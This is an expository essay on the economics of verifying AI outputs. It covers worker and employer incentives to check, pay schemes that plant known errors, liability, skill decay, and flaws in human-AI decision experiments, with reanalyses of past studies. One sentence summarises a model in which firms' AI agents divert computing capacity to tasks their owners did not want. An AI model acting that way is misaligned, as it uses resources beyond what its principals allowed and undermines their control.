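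Suppose someone starts out giving the good state a 50% chance and is right 70% of the time without AI. They might be able to buy any amount of information at an entropy cost and choose to stop at 70%, or, as in an example from Boyacı and colleagues, they might be able to buy only a test that is right 70% of the time and costs 0.1 points. A free and accurate AI then rules out the good state in one case in six and raises its probability to 60% in the rest. With entropy costs, the person investigates the remaining cases until 70% sure, and overall accuracy rises to 75%. With the fixed-price test, testing at 60% would gain exactly what it costs. If the person skips the test, accuracy falls to 66.7%, even though there are only two states.

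Boyacı and colleagues find it implausible that free, accurate information would make someone less accurate, and they cite this as a reason to prefer rational inattention. But laboratory tests and mechanics' inspections often have a fixed price, and the guarantee that AI input never lowers accuracy may not hold for decisions that depend on them.

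## When the person who checks and the employer bear different costs

The loan officer in the attention models was rewarded for correct decisions and also made the effort to reach them, so one payoff function was enough to judge the officer's choice. But in most jobs, an employee who skips a check saves their own time, while the employer bears most of the losses from the resulting mistakes.

### Good for the worker, bad for the institution

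Huang and colleagues' model, which generalised the customs clerk's checking rule, is about this difference. A worker chooses what share m of tasks to delegate to an AI and how much effort s, from 0 to 1, to put into checking each output. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand.

Let p_w and p_a be the chances that the worker and the AI get a task right, and let d(s) be the detection probability, which now rises with effort. The share of tasks that end up right is

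P = (1 − m)p_w + m[p_a + (1 − p_a) d(s) p_w].

If the AI costs nothing to run and a task costs C to do by hand, the average cost of the work is

cost = (1 − m)C + m[s + (1 − p_a) d(s) C].

Both parties gain b from a success and lose ℓ from a failure, but the amounts differ, and the institution bears only a fraction ξ of the cost:

worker's utility = b_W P − ℓ_W(1 − P) − cost

institution's utility = b_I P − ℓ_I(1 − P) − ξ × cost.

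In Huang and colleagues' main example, a success is worth 8 points to the worker and 14 to the institution, a failure costs them 6 and 12, and ξ is 0.3. The worker is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Doing a task by hand costs 5(1 − β), where β is the worker's efficiency, so a worker with an efficiency of 0.5 pays 2.5 points per task. The detection function is

d(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs),

where α is the worker's verification reliability, or skill at finding errors. At full effort, a worker with an α of 1 finds two thirds of the AI's errors, and one with an α of 0.1 finds a sixth.

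The verification surplus is what the worker gains by checking a delegated task:

(1 − p_a)[(b_W + ℓ_W)p_w − C] d(s) − s.

For this worker it equals 2.8 × d(s) − s. The first bit of effort raises d(s) at a rate of 2α, so checking is worthwhile only if 5.6α exceeds 1, or α exceeds 0.18. The table shows the worker's best choice at three levels of skill. Gains are relative to doing every task by hand, which gives 75% success.

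| Verification reliability | Checking effort | Success | Worker's gain | Institution's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.18 | 0 | 65.0% | +1.10 | −1.85 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 71.0% | +1.25 | −0.50 |
| 1.00 | 0.68 | 80.2% | +2.03 | +1.73 |

The institution breaks even at a reliability of about 0.37. Between 0.18 and 0.37, the worker checks, but not well enough to make up for the AI's lower accuracy.

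Even the best checker in the table puts in less effort than the institution would like. Raising their effort from 0.68 to 1 would leave them 0.07 points worse off and the institution 0.49 points better off, and would raise success to 82.5%.

A weak checker who accepts everything has no reliance loss under their own payoffs, but should never have delegated under the institution's. Anyone who calls this over-reliance has to specify whose payoffs they are using. Telling the worker more about the AI's accuracy wouldn't change their behaviour, because the model already assumes they know it. If the institution could see who had done the work, it could pay the worker 1.5 points to do a task by hand, and both would be better off.

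### Why delegation jumps

In the table, checking effort rises gradually from zero as skill improves. Delegation can change abruptly, because the worker's utility is a straight line in m:

utility = utility by hand + m × (gain from delegating a task).

The worker delegates everything if the gain is positive and nothing if it is negative. A faster worker, with an efficiency of 0.8, can do a task by hand for 1 point. Delegating without checking would lower this worker's utility from 3.5 to 3.1, so they delegate only if checking is worth at least 0.4 points to them, which happens at a reliability of about 0.352. Just below that level they do every task by hand, and just above it they delegate every task and check with an effort of 0.75. Success then falls from 75% to 74.1% and the institution loses 0.20 points, even though the worker has become slightly better at finding errors.

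A more accurate AI can cause a similar jump. Suppose the fast worker has a reliability of only 0.1, and the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 70%. The worker switches from doing every task by hand to accepting every AI recommendation unchecked, so success falls from 75% to 70% and the institution loses one point.

The jump depends on every delegated task bringing the same gain. Huang and colleagues also model an extra cost of delegation that grows with the square of m. Workers near the threshold then delegate only some of their tasks, but weak checkers still delegate more than is good for the institution.

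Paying workers more for success doesn't reliably help. A worker with an efficiency of 0.5 and a reliability of 0.1 would still accept everything unchecked if the institution gave them one point of its own benefit per success, and the institution would lose another 0.65 points. Rewarding checking can do more if the institution can observe it. With a reward of 0.2 points per unit of effort, this worker would start to check at a reliability of 0.14 instead of 0.18.

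Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the effects visible. They also fitted the model to 38 chest X-ray cases read by one clinician. The clinician was right on 44.7% of the cases alone and 39.5% with an AI, which was itself right on 36.8%. The fitted values imply that this clinician would have preferred to work without the AI. But the fit assumes that the clinician chose their effort optimally, and it leaves out cases in which they overrode a correct AI answer, so it can't show whether people behave as the model assumes.

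### Paying someone to stay vigilant

Employers can rarely see how hard someone has checked an AI's recommendations, so they may pay for accurate results instead of effort. This becomes expensive when the AI is nearly always right. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox". Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

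Suppose an employer pays R for each correct output, the AI is wrong with probability p, and a worker who exerts effort e catches a share e of its errors at a personal cost of e²/2. Effort affects the worker's pay only when the AI is wrong, so the worker chooses e = Rp. To have half the errors caught, the employer must offer R = 0.5/p.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct output | Average pay per output | Errors caught in 10,000 outputs |
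|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 500 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 5 |

In every row, the effort costs the worker only 0.125 per output. Nearly all the pay is for outputs that would have been right anyway. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe a related effect in investment projects, where better AI makes success more likely even if the worker shirks, which increases the amount employers must pay beyond the cost of the effort.

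Yin and colleagues show that if pay is a linear function of accuracy, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the error rate, to sustain any given level of effort. More complex pay schemes can slow this growth but not stop it. If a worker values each extra euro equally, the employer must pay at least a constant times log(1/p) under any scheme based only on accuracy. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p rises a hundredfold and log(1/p) rises threefold.

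The result holds only if pay can't be negative. An employer who could fine the worker 0.5/p for each wrong output would get the same effort, and a salary of 0.375 per output would cover the worker's average fines and effort at any error rate p. But at an error rate of 0.1%, each fine would be 500, more than a thousand times that salary.

The theorem also holds effort fixed, although less effort is worthwhile when errors are rarer. If an uncaught error costs the employer 50, the ideal effort is 0.5 at an error rate of 1% and 0.05 at 0.1%. The problem is that employers may give up on checks that are still worth making. At a 1% error rate, catching half of the errors saves the employer 0.25 per output and costs the worker 0.125, but no employer would pay 49.75 for it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, firms in this position may delay adopting the AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer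 a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant wrong AI answers in a random share of tasks, for which the right answer is already known, and pay the worker a bonus for correcting each one. With the same effort cost as before, the worker's effort equals the share of planted tasks multiplied by the bonus. Planting errors in 5% of tasks and paying 10 for each one caught gives an effort of 0.5. The bonuses average 0.25 per task, however rarely the AI makes mistakes by itself.

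This works only if workers can't tell which errors are planted, and preparing the tasks also costs money. In tests, the method cut the budget needed for a given statistical precision by about 80% on survey data and 70% on protein data, but the workers were simulated and responded to bonuses exactly as the model assumes. Experiments such as the one by Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues in *When Thinking Pays Off* can test whether real people respond to better incentives.

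Employers could also help people see where to check. Knowledge at Wharton recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people can then concentrate on checking the weak ones, as the customs clerk did with low-confidence forms.

### Verification as the scarce input

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem from one employer to a whole economy. They argue that as AI makes work cheap to produce, growth will depend on how much of it people can afford to verify. In their model, the cost of verifying a task is

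wage of the expert × time until the truth emerges / the expert's experience.

A compiler finds some programming errors in milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was good. Catalini and colleagues count that wait as a cost because someone is liable for the outcome in the meantime. Experience lowers the cost by letting an expert judge work before the results are known, but it also raises the expert's wage. If one expert has twice the experience of another and charges three times as much, verification by the first costs 50% more.

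The "verifiable share" of the economy is the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people and that people can afford to verify. Suppose AI is cheaper on 80% of tasks, people can afford to verify 50%, and 40% meet both conditions. The verifiable share is then 40%, and firms could save money by automating another 40% that nobody can afford to verify. Catalini and colleagues measure the danger by the "measurability gap", which here is 80 − 50 = 30 percentage points. The gap is smaller than the unverifiable 40% because it also subtracts the 10% of tasks that people can afford to verify but AI can't do more cheaply than people.

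Firms have a reason to automate unchecked tasks if they keep the savings and others bear much of the harm. Catalini and colleagues predict that measured output would then grow faster than its real value.

The weak point of this argument is that Catalini and colleagues assume human time will keep limiting verification instead of demonstrating it. Their formula for verification costs includes only human experts. They discuss a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI eventually automates every task that is essential to growth. If verification is one of those tasks, human checkers stop being a bottleneck, and growth depends on computing power. Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI checking another AI may share its blind spots, as in the VeriHarness cases. That doesn't show that human time must remain the limit, because software tests and formal proofs can catch errors without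 copying the first AI's judgment.

### A duty to check everything

The customs clerk could decide that a check wasn't worth the time. Lawyers have less freedom, because they are responsible for what they submit to a court. Austin, in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, a post on the legal technology site eDiscovery Today, summarises an argument by the legal scholar Joshua Yuvaraj, who points out that courts in several countries have reprimanded lawyers for inaccurate AI-generated submissions. His formula is

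net value of AI = efficiency gains − verification costs.

Yuvaraj argues that the duty to verify can use up the time that AI saves. In the clerk's problem, this duty removes the option of accepting an output unchecked. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the clerk would save €18.00 per form by accepting the AI's forms unchecked instead of filling them in by hand. If a rule required the clerk to check every form, the saving would fall to €14.44. The AI would still be valuable because checking a form is much cheaper than filling one in.

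Legal work may be different, because reading the cases is a large part of writing a brief. Suppose a brief takes 10 hours to write without AI and an hour to draft with it, but the AI draft cites 30 cases that the lawyer has to check.

| Time to check each case | Total time with AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 11 hours | −1 hour |
| 15 minutes | 8.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 5 minutes | 3.5 hours | 6.5 hours |

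One objection to Yuvaraj's argument is that lawyers also have to check briefs that they or their juniors wrote without AI, so only the additional checking should count against the AI. Another is that checking time depends on the tool. If a tool links each citation to the relevant passage, checking a case might take five minutes instead of 20. The formula is a useful reminder to count checking time, but it doesn't imply that the net value will be low. To know the net value, somebody would have to measure how long checking takes in each kind of legal work.

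### What the payoffs leave out

A payoff function can include every cost and benefit to the employee and the employer and still omit costs to others. Harm to third parties is the easiest of these to add, at least in principle. At 97% AI accuracy, the customs clerk's €5 check wasn't worth making. If each wrong form also cost someone else more than about €28, the check would be worthwhile once everyone's costs were counted. Making the clerk's firm pay for that harm would give it a reason to check.

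Liability doesn't always have this effect. At 99.9% accuracy, the outside harm would have to exceed about €6,070 per wrong form before the firm checked anything. Below that, liability would compensate the victims without preventing any errors. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) finds that holding an AI's operators liable can be desirable only if it leads them to monitor the system. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies how to divide liability between the user and a manufacturer who chooses how accurate the AI will be.

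Some harm is hard to assign to any one firm. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert computing capacity to tasks the owners didn't want, which raises the risk of an economy-wide loss. Each firm ignores its tiny contribution to that risk. In this model, simply spending more on verification doesn't necessarily make people better off, because wages rise and make useful AI work less profitable, which partly offsets the benefit. A small, coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can help.

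Retained skill is a cost that falls in the future. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, cites a study in which doctors' rate of finding precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had been exposed to AI assistance. The study was observational, and other researchers have disputed whether AI caused the fall. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, also derives the share of work that people must stay engaged in to keep their skill constant:

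γ / (φπ + γ).

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how fast people learn from its failures, and γ is how fast skill fades. With Bauer's values for software development, the share is 75% when the AI fails 30% of the time, and it would be 99% if the failure rate fell to 1% and nothing else changed. This increase follows from the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. If they also learned from cases the AI got right, or from planted errors, they could keep their skill with less work.

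An employer can include skill in its payoffs by treating practice as an investment. If the customs clerk's detection probability fell from 80% to 60%, the cost of checking a 95%-accurate AI's forms would rise from €7.80 to €9.60 per form. Filling in one form in 20 by hand would add about €0.61 to the average cost per form, so it would be worthwhile if it prevented the decline. Practice is a less attractive investment if staff may leave and take their skills with them. Catalini and colleagues argue that firms will automate the junior work through which people become experts, leaving fewer people who can verify AI later. In their model, if practice and formal education matter equally and practice time falls by three quarters, the stock of expertise eventually halves and, at constant wages, the cost of verification doubles.

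Responsibility is harder to express as a payoff. A firm can promise to compensate clients for errors. Bauer points out that this promise costs less for a firm whose staff can still catch the AI's mistakes, so offering it can also show clients that the firm has kept that ability. But if a client can prove fault only half the time, the payment has to be twice the loss to cover it on average, and courts in common-law countries may treat the excess as a penalty and refuse to enforce it.

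Compensation also can't capture a duty that people aren't supposed to pay to avoid. If a lawyer's duty to verify were modeled as a fine in the payoffs, a lawyer with a sufficiently accurate AI should skip the check and occasionally pay the fine. Treating the duty as a limit on the available choices avoids this result. The benchmark is then the best policy that includes a check, and a lawyer who submits an unchecked brief falls short of it even if every citation is correct.

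## Whether experiments tell participants enough to decide well

The formal models all start from known payoffs and probabilities, but participants in an experiment know only what the researchers tell them. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that researchers can call participants' decisions biased only if a rational agent with the same instructions and signals could have worked out the best answer. If it couldn't, participants have to guess part of the problem, and a low score may mean only that they guessed differently from the researchers.

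### What participants need to know

The main example is an imagined experiment in which people decide whether to book flights, with help from an AI that predicts delays. To find the best answer, a rational participant would need to know:

- the possible states (the flight leaves on time or late)
- the available actions (book it or don't)
- the signals (the flight's details and the AI's prediction)
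- how the signals relate to the states (how often flights run late, and how often the AI predicts a delay for late flights and for punctual ones)
- the scoring rule, which gives the payoff for each action in each state.

Researchers can supply the fourth item by stating the prior and the AI's error rates, or by showing participants a sample of past flights with predictions and outcomes. If they show a sample, the right benchmark is an agent who has seen only that sample. Participants don't need a prior if the signal already contains the posterior, as when a reliable AI puts the chance of a delay at 30%.

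One version of the experiment uses these payoffs, in dollars.

| | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Don't book | −0.50 | 0.80 |

If p is the chance of a delay, booking has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 1.5p and not booking has one of −0.5 + 1.3p. Booking is better when

0.5 − 1.5p > −0.5 + 1.3p, which simplifies to p < 1/2.8, or about 36%.

In a simpler version, participants start with $10 and lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that runs late or turn down one that leaves on time. The two mistakes cost the same, so the threshold is 50%. Under this rule, booking a flight with a 40% chance of delay leaves a participant with 10 cents more on average than turning it down, but under the first rule it leaves them with 12 cents less. If the researchers don't tell participants the rule, some will book this flight and others won't, and the researchers will classify one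 group as mistaken whichever rule they use in their analysis.

Participants also need to know the prior to decide well. Suppose they know that the AI is right 80% of the time, for both late and punctual flights, but not how often flights run late. If the AI then warns of a delay, they can't work out how likely a delay is.

| Flights that run late | Chance of delay after a warning | Best choice, first rule | Best choice, equal costs |
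|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | Book | Book |
| 15% | 41% | Don't book | Book |
| 20% | 50% | Don't book | Either |
| 50% | 80% | Don't book | Don't book |

A participant who books after a warning overrides an AI that is right 80% of the time. If 10% of flights run late, booking is still the best choice under both rules.

In Hullman and colleagues' example, participants know the AI is 80% accurate and see its "confidence in its prediction" for each flight. The researchers in the example find that people who get explanations follow wrong advice more often, and conclude that explanations promote over-reliance. Hullman and colleagues object that the confidence figure is the probability of a correct prediction given only the flight's features, rather than given both the features and the prediction. This objection is too strict for a model that always makes the same prediction from the same features,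 because the two probabilities are then equal. But participants still have to guess what "confidence" means, and someone who reads it as a vague measure of the AI's quality will use it differently from someone who reads it as a probability.

### What the audit found

Hullman and colleagues checked how often experiments have such gaps by examining 46 studies drawn at random from a survey of AI-assisted decision-making by Vivian Lai and colleagues. The survey covered 2018 to 2021, although three of the sampled studies are older. Seven studies involved judgments with no correct answer, such as whether an algorithm seemed fair or a film recommendation was appealing. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as over-reliance.

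| | Yes | Sometimes | No | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants had enough information to find the best answer | 7 | 3 | 25 | 4 |
| Researchers scored answers by the rule that set participants' pay | 7 | 1 | 25 | 6 |
| Pay was the same whatever participants answered | 14 | 1 | 16 | 7 |

(The last row leaves out a study that asked doctors only how useful they found an AI tool.)

Only four studies have a "yes" in both of the first two rows, and one of those paid a flat fee. The coders counted flat pay as a clear scoring rule because it gives every answer the same score, but this makes finishing quickly the best policy. Only three of the 39 studies, then, gave participants enough information, paid them for good answers and judged them by the same standard. Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and the same four co-authors wrote two of the three.

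Even researchers who had specified the problem well rarely compared participants with the best attainable score. Some paid a carefully designed bonus but then reported plain accuracy, which treats 100% as attainable. In the insurance example, the rational agent got only 78 of the 100 disputed claims right.

The exact counts depend on judgment. Two of the authors divided the studies between them, coded their shares separately and discussed the difficult cases, so only one person classified each of the easier ones. Jessica Hullman gave an earlier count on her blog in January 2024, when the team had excluded 11 studies instead of seven. In that count, 6 of the remaining 35 studies gave participants enough information. The published count is 10 of 39, including the three that did so only in some conditions. If all four unclear studies had also passed, the total would be 14, still a minority.

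The sample ends in 2021, and reviews of later work cover different questions. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) examines how researchers paid participants in 97 crowdsourced studies published up to November 2023. Of the 88 that described the pay, 41 mentioned only a base payment. Only five of the 97 discussed how the researchers had explained the pay to participants, and the explanation wasn't always true. In one study, the researchers promised a bonus to at least the top half of participants and then gave it to everyone. This sample overlaps with the earlier one because both draw on Lai and colleagues' survey. Raees and Papangelis, who searched for papers on appropriate reliance up to December 2025, didn't record what participants knew about payoffs or probabilities. However, 20 of their 22 papers used lay people or crowd workers, who could seldom use professional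 experience to fill gaps in the instructions.

Anyone who tried to repeat the audit on newer papers would struggle to find out what participants saw. Jason Collins has read hundreds of experiments in this field while looking for ways to use AI in financial decisions. His *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of the papers had open data, and that most didn't describe their software in enough detail for anyone to rebuild it. About 20% of the researchers he emailed sent their materials within a day, but most never replied.

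### Where participants lose points

When the problem is fully specified, researchers can ask why someone fell short of the best answer. Hullman and colleagues identify a possible loss at each step a rational agent would take. Suppose that 20% of flights run late and the AI is right 80% of the time. If the AI warns of a delay, the true chance of one is 50%, and under the first scoring rule a participant shouldn't book. The table shows four ways a participant could end up booking anyway.

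| Source of loss | What goes wrong | Chance of delay the participant has in mind |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Thinks only 5% of flights run late | 17% |
| Receiver | Overlooks the warning | 20% |
| Updating | Notices the warning but adjusts too little | 30% |
| Optimisation | Judges the chance correctly but picks the wrong action | 50% |

All four participants lose an average of 40 cents on the flight, and their bookings look identical. But the first needs better information about flights, the second a clearer display, the third help with probabilities and the fourth help with the payoffs. Researchers could tell them apart by asking each one how often flights run late, what the AI predicted and how likely a delay is now. They would not be able to identify these causes from the reliance and discrimination losses that Guo and colleagues measure, because those losses describe only the pattern of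 final choices.

Misunderstanding the task can contribute to any of the four losses. A participant may skim the instructions or think that "late" means cancelled. Hullman and colleagues therefore point out that a test for any bias also tests whether participants understood the task. They do not settle when researchers can measure each loss separately.

### Asking for a probability

A decision to book shows only that the participant thinks a delay is unlikely enough to justify booking. If researchers ask for the probability of a delay instead, they can work out the best decision under any payoffs. Someone who reports 40% should turn the flight down under the first rule and book it under the second. This method works only if participants have a reason to report what they believe.

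An obvious way to pay for accuracy gives them a reason not to. Count a late flight as 1 and a punctual one as 0, and pay one dollar minus the distance between the participant's report and the outcome. Someone who believes that the chance of delay is 40% would expect to earn

0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 52 cents

by reporting 40%. If they reported zero, they would earn nothing when the flight was late and a dollar when it was on time, for an average of 60 cents. A participant who understood the rule would report zero, and the researchers might mistake this for overconfidence.

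A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if nobody can expect to do better by reporting something other than their true belief. One such rule pays a dollar minus the square of the distance. If a participant believes that the probability is p and reports q, their expected payment is

1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²,

which is highest when q equals p. At a belief of 40%, an honest report earns 76 cents on average and a report of zero earns 60.

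However, the penalty for being slightly wrong is tiny. Reporting 50% instead of 40% costs one cent, so participants have little reason to think hard about the difference.

Researchers can also turn the flight payoffs into a proper rule by asking for a probability and booking the flight for the participant if the reported probability is below 36%. An honest report then never lowers the expected payment, but a participant who believes the probability is 10% earns just as much by reporting 30%. To learn people's actual beliefs, researchers need a strictly proper rule, such as the squared one, under which every false report lowers the expected payment.

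### Testing the design before the experiment

Hullman and colleagues recommend working out how an ideal participant would do before recruiting any real ones. They call this design analysis.

In the simpler version of the flight experiment, participants make 20 decisions and lose 50 cents for each mistake. If 20% of flights run late and participants see only the prediction of the AI that is right 80% of the time, copying it earns $8 on average, the same as booking every flight without looking at the prediction. The AI's advice is therefore worth nothing in this experiment, and the researchers can't tell from participants' earnings whether they used it. Under the first scoring rule, booking every flight earns 20 cents per flight and following the AI earns about 33 cents, so an experiment with those payoffs could show whether people use the advice well.

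Most designs are too complicated for this kind of arithmetic, but researchers can simulate the ideal participant on a computer. The simulation also helps them choose how many people to recruit and check that the pay will be fair. At a minimum, the experiment must be able to distinguish an ideal participant who sees the signal from one who doesn't.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to their example about salting a car park. If participants received a dollar a night, plus or minus a cent for each point, a rational participant would earn 92.0 cents a night without the chart and 94.3 cents with it, an increase of only 2.5%.

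Wu and colleagues found a similar weakness in an award-winning study on bus arrival times, which Hullman had co-authored with Michael Fernandes and others. Fernandes and colleagues reported that with one of the best displays, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the best possible score. But participants could have ignored the display, left for the bus stop at the same well-chosen time in every trial, and still averaged between 90% and 96% of the best score, depending on the version of the task. Wu and colleagues suggest subtracting from every payment an amount that almost anyone would earn, so that the remainder depends more on whether participants used the display.

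An experiment can give participants a fully specified decision problem and still fail to address the question it was meant to study. Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment on election forecasts in which participants choose whether to vote, and earn 25 cents if their candidate wins a simulated election. The simulation ignores their votes, but the instructions don't make this clear. The imagined researchers conclude that one forecast display leads to better voting decisions, although voting has no effect on anyone's payoff. If they charged 25 cents to vote and explained the simulation, the best choice would clearly be never to vote. The experiment would then measure how many participants were confused, not how forecasts affect voters.

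### When the stated accuracy is wrong for the experiment

Participants may also get instructions that are complete but don't match the cases they see. In the audit, this most often happened when researchers told participants an AI's accuracy on earlier test data and then showed them cases on which its accuracy was different.

Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 people to predict, with an AI's help, whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Different groups were told that the AI was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate, and one group was told nothing about its accuracy. Each figure was the real accuracy of a model that the researchers had tested on 500 speed daters. But by design, every group saw the same predictions, and exactly 16 of the first 20 were right. After those 20 cases, participants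 learned how well they and the AI had done.

A participant who was told that the AI was 95% accurate on 500 test cases has now seen it get 16 of 20 new cases right. An AI with 95% accuracy would get 16 or fewer right less than 2% of the time. If the participant thinks the new cases are just like the test cases, they should pool the two sets, which gives 491 correct out of 520, or 94%. If they suspect that the new cases are different, they should rely more on the 80% they have just seen. The instructions don't specify whether the new cases are like the test cases, so no single level of reliance is correct for the remaining 20.

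This doesn't invalidate the experiment's findings about trust. Because the researchers assigned the stated accuracy at random, they could show that a higher figure made people switch to the AI's answer more often, and that the effect shrank once people had seen the AI perform. Hullman and colleagues accept causal conclusions of this kind from underspecified experiments. For example, a randomised one can show that people make more accurate decisions with an AI than without it, but not that the people without it decided badly given what they knew.

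Even when the stated accuracy is right, feedback may also change the best answer to a case during the experiment, because a rational participant would learn from each result. A fixed benchmark would count some of this learning as error.

### Is a fully specified experiment worth running?

Some researchers deliberately leave out priors and payoffs because people outside the laboratory rarely know them. Hullman replies on her blog that participants don't bring their real goals into an experiment. A traveller with a wedding to attend has a reason to study a flight carefully that a participant lacks. If the instructions leave gaps, each participant fills them in differently, and there is no reason to expect the resulting mixture to resemble real behaviour. This is a good argument against calling the mixture biased, but it doesn't show that people in fully specified experiments behave more like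 real travellers. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that applying any laboratory result to the world is "a leap of faith".

The objection is stronger when participants are experts, because they know a great deal that the instructions don't mention, and this knowledge may be wrong for the experiment. Suppose a radiologist knows that 1% of the scans in their clinic show cancer, but researchers have made half of the scans in the experiment cancerous to save time. An AI that is right on 90% of both healthy and cancerous scans flags one as cancer. At the clinic's rate, the chance of cancer is about 8%, but in the experiment it is 90%. A radiologist who dismisses the flag is using the best information they have, but the researchers would record a serious mistake. Hullman and colleagues suggest collecting experts' own predictions and including them among the signals, as Guo and colleagues' framework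 does.

Some decisions may not fit the format. One reader of Hullman's blog had studied hospital patients whose condition suddenly worsens. The possible responses range from a bag of fluids to an emergency team, and a patient who responds well to treatment never has the crisis that the AI predicted, so nobody knows whether the warning was right. Researchers can describe how doctors respond to such warnings, but they have no agreed best response to compare that with.

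Better instructions may also make little difference to what people do. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies helped people understand an accuracy figure but didn't necessarily improve their reliance on the AI. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's overall accuracy generally affected people's willingness to follow it more than its confidence did, although confidence, unlike overall accuracy, differs from case to case. Complete instructions make such results easier to interpret because researchers can rule out missing information as the cause. A short comprehension test before the experiment can also identify people who don't understand the rules.

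Money may not change behaviour much either. In the speed-dating experiment, a bonus of 10 cents per correct prediction had no significant effect on trust. Hullman and colleagues reply that this is to be expected when participants can earn little more by using the signal, as with the salting chart. They also say their argument is about what researchers can conclude from an experiment, whether or not participants respond to the pay.

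Their list of requirements leaves out the cost of effort. Under the first flight rule, using the AI's predictions is worth about 13 cents per flight. If studying each prediction takes a minute and the participant could earn $10 an hour on another task, that minute is worth about 17 cents, so the participant is better off booking every flight without looking at the predictions. The researchers would record a loss on every flight with a warning, even though this participant, like the loan officer who stopped investigating at 80%, made the best use of their time.

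## Reanalyses of past experiments against the rational benchmark

Researchers can apply the rational benchmark to old experiments if the data record what participants saw and how they answered. Guo and colleagues did this for three published experiments, on fake hotel reviews, law school admission questions and predictions of re-arrest.

### Estimating the agent's score

The rational agent knows how often the person and the AI are right for every signal, but researchers have only a limited set of answers. When there are few signals, such as the three types of insurance claim, researchers can count how often the person and the AI were right for each type. This is harder with texts because almost every text is different.

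Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the benchmark in two ways. They get the upper bound by treating the recorded data as the true probabilities. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 1,000 cases, each is right half the time, and nothing in the cases indicates which one is right. No agent could expect to get more than 500 right. But if every case occurs only once, one party is right 100% of the time on each case in the data, so the estimated agent overfits, in effect memorising the answers, and scores 1,000.

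For the lower bound, an algorithm sorts similar cases into groups, and the agent sees only which group a case belongs to. Grouping removes information from the signal, so it cannot raise the agent's expected score. But if the groups are too small, chance patterns inflate the estimated score. In the same example, choosing the party that was right more often in each group would appear to give 54% accuracy with groups of 100 and 62% with groups of ten, although either policy would get only 50% of new cases right. Guo and colleagues use cross-validation to detect this overfitting. They choose the number of groups by weighing a higher score against a larger gap between scores on the data used to form the groups and scores on held-out data.

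They estimate the mis-reliant benchmark for each participant at that person's own reliance level. They repeat every calculation on random samples of the data (bootstrapping) to measure how much the results vary by chance. Bootstrapping doesn't correct for overfitting, because the agent can memorise each sample too.

The main results use the upper bound, and Guo and colleagues report that the lower bound supports the same conclusions. This check matters because an agent who has memorised every case picks the right answer whenever either party has it, which is the outcome-based standard. But the check may be weaker than it looks, because Guo and colleagues describe splitting the data at random, and each row is one participant's answer to one question. If many participants answered the same question, it can appear in both parts of the split, and the agent can pass the test by remembering the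 answer.

### Hotel reviews: an AI that was too good

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked online workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each group had 80 people, and each person judged 20 reviews. The AI, a simple model based on word counts, was right on 87% of the reviews.

| What participants saw | Correct answers |
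|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1% |
| AI's answer | 61.9% |
| AI's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| AI's answer and a heatmap of influential words | 72.5% |
| AI's answer and a statement that it is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan concluded that people did better as the AI's influence on them increased, but lost some independence. Guo and colleagues point out that always following the AI would have beaten every group, and even a perfect discriminator who followed the AI only as often as the participants did. The rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the AI's own accuracy, so participants had little chance of complementary performance.

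With the heatmap, participants' final answers matched the AI's on 78.7% of reviews. The next table uses published accuracy figures to roughly compare these participants with an agent who knows whether the person or the AI is right, as in the upper bound. The comparison assumes that unaided people are right 51.1% of the time, whether or not the AI is right.

| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best choice between the two answers | 93.6% |
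| Always following the AI | 87.0% |
| Best choice when following the AI as often as participants did | 79.0% |
| Participants with the heatmap | 72.5% |

On these assumptions, participants lost 14.6 percentage points by following the AI too rarely and 6.5 by following it in the wrong cases. No one could have added more than 6.6 points to the AI's accuracy.

Participants who knew the AI's accuracy could have scored higher with less work by copying its answers, so effort doesn't explain why they still fell short. But they had little money at stake, since the bonus was two cents per correct answer and copying the AI on all 20 reviews would have earned them about five cents more.

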